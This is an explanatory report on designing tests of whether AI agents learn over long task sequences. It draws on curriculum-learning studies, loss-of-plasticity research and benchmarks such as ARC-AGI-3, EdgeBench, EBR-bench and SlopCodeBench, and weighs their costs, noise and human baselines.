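The programs Astra wrote for the maze game tu93 are better evidence of transfer, because it added to them as it encountered new rules. A tester could measure their value by starting two copies of Astra on the last level, one with the programs and notes from earlier levels and one without. If both copies needed about the same number of actions, the earlier work would have contributed little.

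### Starting small

The designed order saved 15 actions in the invented example. Research on training suggests the real figure could be much larger, zero or negative.

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) trained a small network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. The sentences came from an artificial language with about 23 words, singular and plural nouns, and relative clauses that could separate a noun from its verb, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It sometimes matched a verb to a distant noun correctly but got a nearby pair wrong.

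Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first used 10,000 simple sentences. Each later phase replaced another 2,500 of them with complex sentences, so the last phase contained only complex ones. The network now learned the language and handled new sentences well.

The network also succeeded when Elman trained it on the full language from the start but limited its memory at first. In the first phase, the network lost its record of earlier words after every third or fourth word, and this interval grew in later phases. The restriction in effect hid the long sentences until the network had learned from the short ones. The result interested people who study children, since children's memory also grows while they learn to speak.

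Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat the finding and got the opposite result. They used the same kind of network on six versions of a similar language, most of which added rules of meaning (only people can walk something, and the thing they walk must be a dog). One group of networks trained throughout on a mixture of 75% complex sentences, while another started with simple sentences and worked up to that mixture. Both groups made 26 passes through their training sentences, and each condition had twenty networks.

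Starting with simple sentences didn't improve results in any of the six versions, and overall it made them worse. The advantage of starting with the full mixture grew as relative clauses became more closely tied in meaning to the nouns they described, as they are in English. Rohde and Plaut found one exception, a language in which every sentence was complex and the clauses were unrelated to each other. Starting with simple sentences cut the error for that language from 0.105 to 0.064.

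They also repeated the experiment with training settings like Elman's. Starting small still did worse, with an error of 0.107 against 0.088 without it, and both errors were far higher than the 0.0042 they got with their own settings. This suggests that Elman's settings were poor for this task, and that the original failure had less to do with the order of the sentences than it seemed.

They argue that such networks learn short, simple patterns first anyway, even from a mixture of simple and complex sentences. Simplified sentences can also lead a network to organise what it learns in a way that it later has to undo. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) found that limiting the network's memory was also unnecessary.

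Elman noted that some problems are easier to learn from the whole range of examples, because a narrow selection leads the learner to the wrong general rule. The same can happen in a game. The agent that thought wa30 was about pushing boxes cleared level 1 but then failed level 2. An early level can therefore make a later one harder, in which case a cold-start run might do better than one that follows the designed order.

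### Is it the order or the amount?

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the idea its usual form in machine learning. It proposed that an easy-to-hard order could speed up training and lead to a better final solution, much as an engineer might solve a simplified version of a problem first and use that answer as a starting point for the full version.

Many later experiments changed the order of the examples and the size of the training set together, because a curriculum usually starts with a small set of easy examples and adds harder ones. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) separated the two changes with a control called a random curriculum, in which the training set grows on the same schedule but the examples come in random order. This control applies the shuffled-order run from the example to training.

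Researchers trained more than 25,000 image-recognition models. On two standard sets of photographs, they tried 180 schedules, each with easy examples first, hard examples first and random order. Picking the best of 180 schedules favours lucky results, so they compared the best schedule with the best of 180 sets of ordinary runs. None of the three orders gave a significant improvement. Where growing the training set seemed to help slightly, random order worked at least as well as the other two.

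Easy-first order clearly helped when the researchers cut training from the normal 100 passes through the images to five or one. It also helped when some of the images had wrong labels. Hard-first order helped in neither case.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur also found that similar networks learn the same images in much the same order under ordinary training. This fits Rohde and Plaut's explanation, because there is less need to sort examples by difficulty when a network already learns the easy ones first.

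An agent in a new game is in some ways more like the short runs, since it has perhaps a few dozen actions per level. The designed order may therefore matter more in a test than it usually does in training. This comparison is loose because these networks learned by changing their weights, while most agents learn a game through their context and notes.

### Mixed results for language models

Recent studies of language models disagree about order too. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) trained several families of models on artificial reasoning problems that combine simpler steps, about the closest this research comes to compounding levels. With the amount of training held fixed, easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order, whether the models learned from worked solutions or by reinforcement, which rewards correct answers. The study suggests that models may learn surface patterns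 instead of the underlying rules, in which case order would matter less.

By contrast, *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that order alone could substantially change how well models reasoned about mathematics. It kept the data and training budget the same, tried both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders, and measured difficulty in five ways. *mR3* (2025) trained models to judge other models' answers and tried six orders, of which easy-to-hard gave the best results. It counted a problem as hard if another model often got it wrong.

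These results don't necessarily conflict, because one study can find no consistent advantage across many cases while another finds a large effect in one of them. But using the same test to choose the best of several orders and to measure its benefit can exaggerate that benefit. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur corrected for this.

Model size may also matter. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), small models trained less stably on randomly ordered data than on data in three orders based on linguistic difficulty, particularly late in training. The gap narrowed as the models grew. If agents follow the same pattern, the strongest ones will depend least on a well-ordered set of levels, but a study of training stability is not enough to assume this.

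### When it pays to split a problem

Theory explains more clearly when easier steps should help. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) measures a problem's difficulty by how rarely the model produces a correct chain of reasoning. Training in stages saves effort if and only if the stages combined are no harder than the final problem, ignoring constant factors.

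Suppose a model solves the final problem once in 1,000 tries, so it needs about 1,000 tries to get a success to learn from. If it can reach that success through three easier stages, and it succeeds once in 10 tries at each, it needs only about 30. But if each stage takes 500 tries, the three take 1,500, and attempting the final problem directly would have taken fewer.

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a problem that divides naturally into steps. A machine starts in some state, and at each step a fixed rule combines the current state with the next input to give a new state. An example is keeping a running total on a clock face. The learner doesn't know the rule and has to predict the state after T steps. It can ask for the correct state at any step, and each question counts equally, whichever step it asks about.

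Methods that work on the whole sequence need a number of questions proportional to T. A learner can instead learn short stretches and chain them together, but the errors add up. To guarantee a total error of at most 25% across ten stretches, it must get the error on each stretch down to 2.5%. Chaining single steps requires such high accuracy on each step that the saving in questions disappears.

Rajaraman and colleagues solve this with boosting, an older technique that trains a series of rough models, each focused on the cases the previous ones got wrong, and combines their predictions by vote. This makes the short stretches accurate enough to chain. With one level of splitting, the number of questions grows roughly with the square root of T, so a sequence 10,000 times as long needs about 100 times as many questions. Splitting the stretches repeatedly makes the number grow more slowly than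 any fixed power of T.

A similar proof covers a model that learns from being told whether its final answer is right. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of getting through any ten steps. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is about 1 in 1,000, so it very rarely gets a correct answer to learn from. If it practises on ten-step blocks and builds up to longer ones, the amount of training it needs depends mainly on how well it can do the short blocks.

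The proof assumes that the same rule applies at every step, that nothing is random, and that the current state contains everything that matters about the past. Any stretch of a long problem is then a complete short problem. Compounding levels differ because each adds a rule, so level 5 requires more than playing levels 1 to 4 in sequence. The result explains why practice on short versions of a task can help so much, but it doesn't predict how much a tutorial will help in ARC-AGI-3.

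The companion paper, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't depend on easy problems. The model chooses its own training problems by checking its answers and asking for worked solutions only where it fails. Cutting a model's error rate from 1% to 0.1% normally takes about ten times as many worked solutions, but with this method it takes only about one and a half times as many. The model still needs a large supply of problems and an efficient way to check its answers.

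This suggests adding a run in which the agent decides what to practise before it attempts level 5. Epoch AI's board game already gives agents some of this freedom, but the models Epoch AI tested in July 2026 used it poorly, mostly practising with one type of deck.

### A tutorial reduces what it is meant to test

The only purpose of a training curriculum is to produce a better system, so a tutorial succeeds if it makes the next problem easier. In a test, the same help can hide the ability the tester wants to measure.

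*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a curriculum as an indirect form of exploration. The trainer chooses problems of suitable difficulty, so the model finds useful experience more easily than it would on its own. One method in the paper starts the model near the end of a worked solution and moves the starting point backward as the model improves. This is sensible in training, but in a test it would give away most of the answer.

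ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure exploration and the ability to work out a goal. But its first level is designed to teach the player how the game works, and later levels introduce more rules. The designers have therefore done part of the exploring for the player by deciding which rule to isolate and when to introduce the next one, much as a scientist decides which experiment to run. A bookkeeper starting at a new firm gets no such help, because the first week's invoices can involve all of the firm's rules at once.

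Two invented agents show what a tester could miss:

| | Level 5 in the designed order | Level 5 from a cold start |
|---|---|---|
| Good explorer | 38 actions | 60 actions |
| Poor explorer | 40 actions | 150 actions |

The normal test gives the agents almost the same score, even though the good explorer is clearly the better choice for unfamiliar work with no training material.

Some tests need tutorials. If level 5 is so hard without earlier levels that every agent fails it, the tester can't tell how the agents differ. A test also needs early levels to measure whether an agent remembers what it learned and can combine rules. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% even with tutorials, so making the games harder then would have been pointless.

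Several models now score close to 100% with their developers' tools. Starting those models on later levels, or shuffling the levels, would make the existing games harder without requiring new ones. It would also show whether a model that plays efficiently after a good tutorial can also do so without one.

The tester would need new human baselines for these runs, with a separate group of people for each route to level 5. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at about $12.78 before bonuses. Adding the three missing routes for 55 games, with ten people per route in each game, would take 1,650 attempts and cost roughly $21,000, about as much as one run of Astra.

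## How long must the sequence be?

Adding runs to ARC-AGI-3 is practical partly because a person can play one of its games in minutes. Short sequences like this are easy to repeat and to compare with human play. Long sequences can reveal some failures that take time to develop, just as a bookkeeper's notebook may be easy to use in the tenth week but disorganized by the hundredth.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, gives agents at least 12 hours on each task. It argues that agents usually solve short tasks from memory, because exploring, revising a strategy and building up experience take time. This argument applies less to ARC-AGI-3, whose games are short but have unfamiliar rules.

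### Levels, actions, tokens and hours

The table compares five tests. The two that are new here are Liu's *AgencyBench* (2026), which is based on everyday uses of AI, and Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs.

| Test | One sequence | Time for a person | Length for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | One game of at least six levels | About 20 minutes at most for most players | Up to five times the human number of actions per level |
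| SlopCodeBench | 3 to 8 versions of one program | – | 2 to 31 minutes per version, depending on the model |
| AgencyBench | One scenario of about four tasks | – | About 90 uses of a tool, 1 million tokens and some hours |
| EBR-bench | Ten playthroughs | 20 to 40 hours | Several compactions per playthrough |
| EdgeBench | One task | 57 hours of expert work on average | 12 to 72 hours |

None of these units works for every test. A game that is short for a person can be very long for a search program. In the 2025 trial of ARC-AGI-3, the time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps in one game of 8 to 10 levels, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

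If a test's length is set in hours, a faster model can try more things, and a tester might mistake its speed for better learning. On SlopCodeBench, Kimi K2.6 took an average of 27 minutes per version, while GPT-5.5 took 6, so GPT-5.5 could try many more things in 12 hours.

### When the beginning no longer fits in the context

For a model with fixed weights, a more useful measure of length is often how many times the sequence would fill its context. While everything fits, the model can look back at any earlier move. After that, it has to rely on its notes, its files and whatever compaction has kept.

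If the harness compacts an agent's history three times in each EBR-bench playthrough, it does so thirty times over ten playthroughs. A detail that has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction has about a one in five chance of surviving all thirty, unless the agent writes it down. A test that ends before the first compaction can't detect this kind of loss.

ByteDance Seed ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. The agent scored 5.8 points higher with the larger context after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The gap should have grown if losing old context did increasing damage. Files in the agent's workspace may have preserved what it needed, or twelve hours may be too short for the damage to build up.

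On EBR-bench, though, the same model did better with early compaction. This may be because ten rounds of the same card game mostly require a few general lessons, while engineering work depends more on exact details, such as old error messages.

### Twelve hours on one task

EdgeBench has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games. The agent works in its own workspace, where it can run programs and local tests. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback.

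In one task, the agent has to use the detectors' data to reproduce the analysis of the first gravitational wave ever detected. GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, mostly in jumps. The largest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the main weakness.

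The main experiment gave five models three 12-hour runs on every task, or about 24,000 hours in all. Longer runs and side experiments brought the total to roughly 38,000. For each model, ByteDance Seed took the best score so far at each moment of each run and averaged these scores over all the tasks. The averages closely followed a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

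Here S(t) is the average best score after time t, S_max is the ceiling it approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β controls how steeply the score rises. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and β = 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 53 after eight. Each further doubling of the time adds less.

The log-sigmoid fit had an average R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. A high value is partly to be expected, because a best score can never fall and averaging 402 such curves per model smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The results are good evidence that average progress slows in a regular way, but they give little reason to prefer the log-sigmoid to the other curves.

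When ByteDance Seed fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining hours with a typical error below one point for every model. The curve also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, though only two models did the 72-hour runs.

ByteDance Seed explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share already achieved, then

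dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress per doubling of time is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. ByteDance Seed says the law can fail when a task has strong bottlenecks. An agent stuck on level 4 can't start level 5, so compounding levels are bottlenecks by design, and this explanation doesn't apply to them.

Using the best score so far also hides any decline in the agent's work, one of the failures a long test might reveal. If an agent has a good program after eight hours and ruins it in the ninth, its score stays the same, so the curve can show only that progress has stopped.

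### Would the experience help on another task?

A rising best score could also come from luck, because an agent that tries more often is more likely to find a good solution. To check this, ByteDance Seed tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, comparing one continuous 12-hour run per task with six two-hour attempts, where everything was erased between attempts and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

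That 6.9-point advantage shows that keeping earlier work helps, but not how much the agent learned, because the continuous run kept half-finished programs as well as lessons. An agent that starts again has to rebuild the program even if it remembers exactly how. A tester could separate the effect of the lessons from that of the saved code by giving some restarted agents their old notes but none of their old code.

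Neither version tests whether the experience would help on a different task, because each task starts in a fresh workspace. A test of this could give an agent 12 hours on one delivery-routing problem and then start it on another with its notes, while a second copy starts the new problem without them. If the two do equally well, the first agent may have improved its solution without learning anything it could use elsewhere.

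EdgeBench's results also give some support to shorter tests. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so it reached about three quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time. All five models ranked in the same order at both points.

ByteDance Seed's estimate that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months also comes from two-hour runs. ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which models made similarly weak first attempts and measured how much they improved. The improvement grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The similar starting points make it less likely that the newer models began with more relevant knowledge, although they may have had knowledge that became useful only after the first attempt.

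### The two-thousandth task

Some failures take far longer than two hours of an agent's work to appear. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. They drew the pairs from ImageNet's thousand kinds, which allow about half a million different tasks.

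For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 new ones. Because the researchers chose the pairs at random, later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the accuracy of a linear network, a much simpler kind that can only add up weighted inputs.

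This is loss of plasticity, not forgetting, because the network was tested on each task right after training on it, before later training could cause forgetting. In the accuracy matrix, loss of plasticity lowers the scores on the diagonal, while forgetting lowers the scores below it.

Accuracy sometimes rose over the first ten tasks, so a tester who stopped there might have wrongly concluded that experience was helping. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk on a surface that never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time.

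Dohare and colleagues found that many of the networks' units, the small parts that combine incoming signals, had become inactive or too similar to one another. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least-used units with fresh random ones. A new unit starts with no influence on the output, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation maintained plasticity throughout the ImageNet tests, where a simpler method that penalises large weights also worked well.

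### Larger models lose plasticity later

Those networks were small. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

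The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. Larger models improved for a while first, because knowing other languages helped. The researchers estimate when the decline begins as

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where T is the number of language tasks and P the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For one with seven billion, it predicts about 9 trillion.

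Both predictions go well beyond the largest model Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and the early declines were small enough for differences between the languages to hide them. Still, the results suggest that a short test could miss the decline. The researchers point out that an earlier study of models with more than a billion weights used only eight tasks, which may have been too few to detect it. They also found the decline in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching abruptly between tasks isn't its only cause.

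Researchers have not yet agreed on a remedy for language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured inactive units, growing weights and unusual attention patterns, but none of these consistently predicted when a model would start to decline. *FIRE* (2026) proposes a way to reset weights that balances old knowledge against the ability to learn. It found that fully resetting a language model did more harm than good because the model lost everything it had learned.

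An agent with fixed weights can't lose plasticity in this way, but its thousandth task may still be harder than its first if it has to work with all the notes, files and code it has accumulated.

### Programs that get harder to extend

Orlanski and colleagues test this with SlopCodeBench, a set of 36 coding problems. In one, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files. Later versions must search other languages, recognise patterns in a program's structure and make corrections automatically. An agent that builds the first version around Python has to rewrite much of it when the other languages are required. For each new version, the agent sees only the new requirements and its existing code, not the earlier conversation.

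None of the 15 models completed all the versions of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of the 196 versions. Those tests include all the tests from earlier versions, so an old mistake can count against an agent repeatedly. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only each version's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

The code also got worse. In 77% of the sequences, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, a pattern Orlanski and colleagues call erosion. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight versions. Redundant or duplicated code increased in 75.5% of the sequences, and the average cost of a new version more than doubled from start to finish.

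For comparison, erosion rose in 53% of 473 human-written projects. Agents' code also eroded about five times as fast per step, but the steps aren't equal amounts of work. An agent's step adds a whole feature, while a human project's step is the interval between two randomly chosen changes in its history.

Instructing GPT-5.5 to avoid common bad coding habits lowered its average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the strict pass rate, the share of versions that passed every test, also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With these instructions, most models' code started out cleaner but still got worse at about the same rate. Cleaner code may help over a longer sequence, but it didn't raise the strict pass rate within eight versions.

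The experiment can't show how much of the agents' trouble came from their own earlier code, because later versions may have been harder. Before the fifth version, a tester could give one copy of the agent its own code and another copy a well-designed program that does the same things. Orlanski and colleagues never replace an agent's code during the test, since this would break the link between its early choices and later problems. But as a separate control, the swap would measure how much those choices added to the later problems.

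These problems appeared within three to eight steps, so even a short sequence can reveal accumulating damage, provided each step depends on the agent's earlier work.

### Why Epoch AI stopped at ten playthroughs

Epoch AI dropped its 18-playthrough runs of EBR-bench in September 2026, citing its budget and "consistent null results".

This is good evidence that eight more playthroughs added little for that summer's models. But the models it tested in July had learned little or nothing over ten playthroughs, and an agent that learns nothing from eight practice games probably won't learn much from sixteen. The result may not hold for the newer models that do improve.

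Another way to lengthen the test is to add later levels instead of repeating the same ones. EBR-bench uses the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. A model that has worked out those five days has less to gain from playing them again, but the later days might require it to combine old lessons with new ones.

### Fewer runs, more noise

Longer runs cost more, which leaves less money for repeating them. In September, Epoch AI cut the number of runs in its larger experiments from ten to five to afford more kinds of experiments.

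Suppose a model's final score has a standard deviation of 3 objectives across runs. An average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.9, and an average of five has one of about 1.3. A learning gain is the difference between two such averages, so with five runs of each kind its standard error is about 1.9. A model that had learned nothing would still show a gain of 2 objectives or more about one time in seven.

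Scoring more steps within one run doesn't fully make up for having few runs. If an agent writes down a wrong rule on the first day, it may make the same mistake on the next hundred tasks, so those hundred scores aren't independent evidence. Dohare and colleagues repeated their main image experiments 30 times with different sequences. They estimate that a convincing study of plasticity takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network.

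Technical failures are also more likely to interrupt a long run. ByteDance Seed says GPT-5.4 became less available during the second half of its experiment, which may partly explain why the curve predicted the model's later scores less well. ByteDance Seed thinks a long test should include such interruptions because real users face them. That makes sense for someone choosing a service, but outages don't measure how well the model learns.

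Longer sequences also make human comparisons harder. A participant who played EBR-bench for the full 60 hours would earn $1,800 before bonuses, about 140 times the cost of an ARC-AGI-3 attempt. Some participants dropped out during the month-long study, and Epoch AI let the others stop before their tenth playthrough. The longer a study lasts, the more its results come from people who enjoy the task or are good at it.

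If EdgeBench's average of 57 hours held for all its tasks, one expert attempt at each would take more than 7,600 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and ten attempts at each would take about forty years. The recorded hours show how large the tasks are, but there is no human learning curve to compare with the agents' curves.

Testers could avoid some of this cost by adapting the Vietnamese test that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used. They could put an agent through months of work, save a copy every week, and give each copy the same short, unfamiliar games. If the later copies needed more actions than the earlier ones, the agent's accumulated notes and habits would be hindering it. People would only have to play the short games, so the human baseline would stay cheap. Testers would still need several long runs, because one bad note in the first week could affect every later copy.
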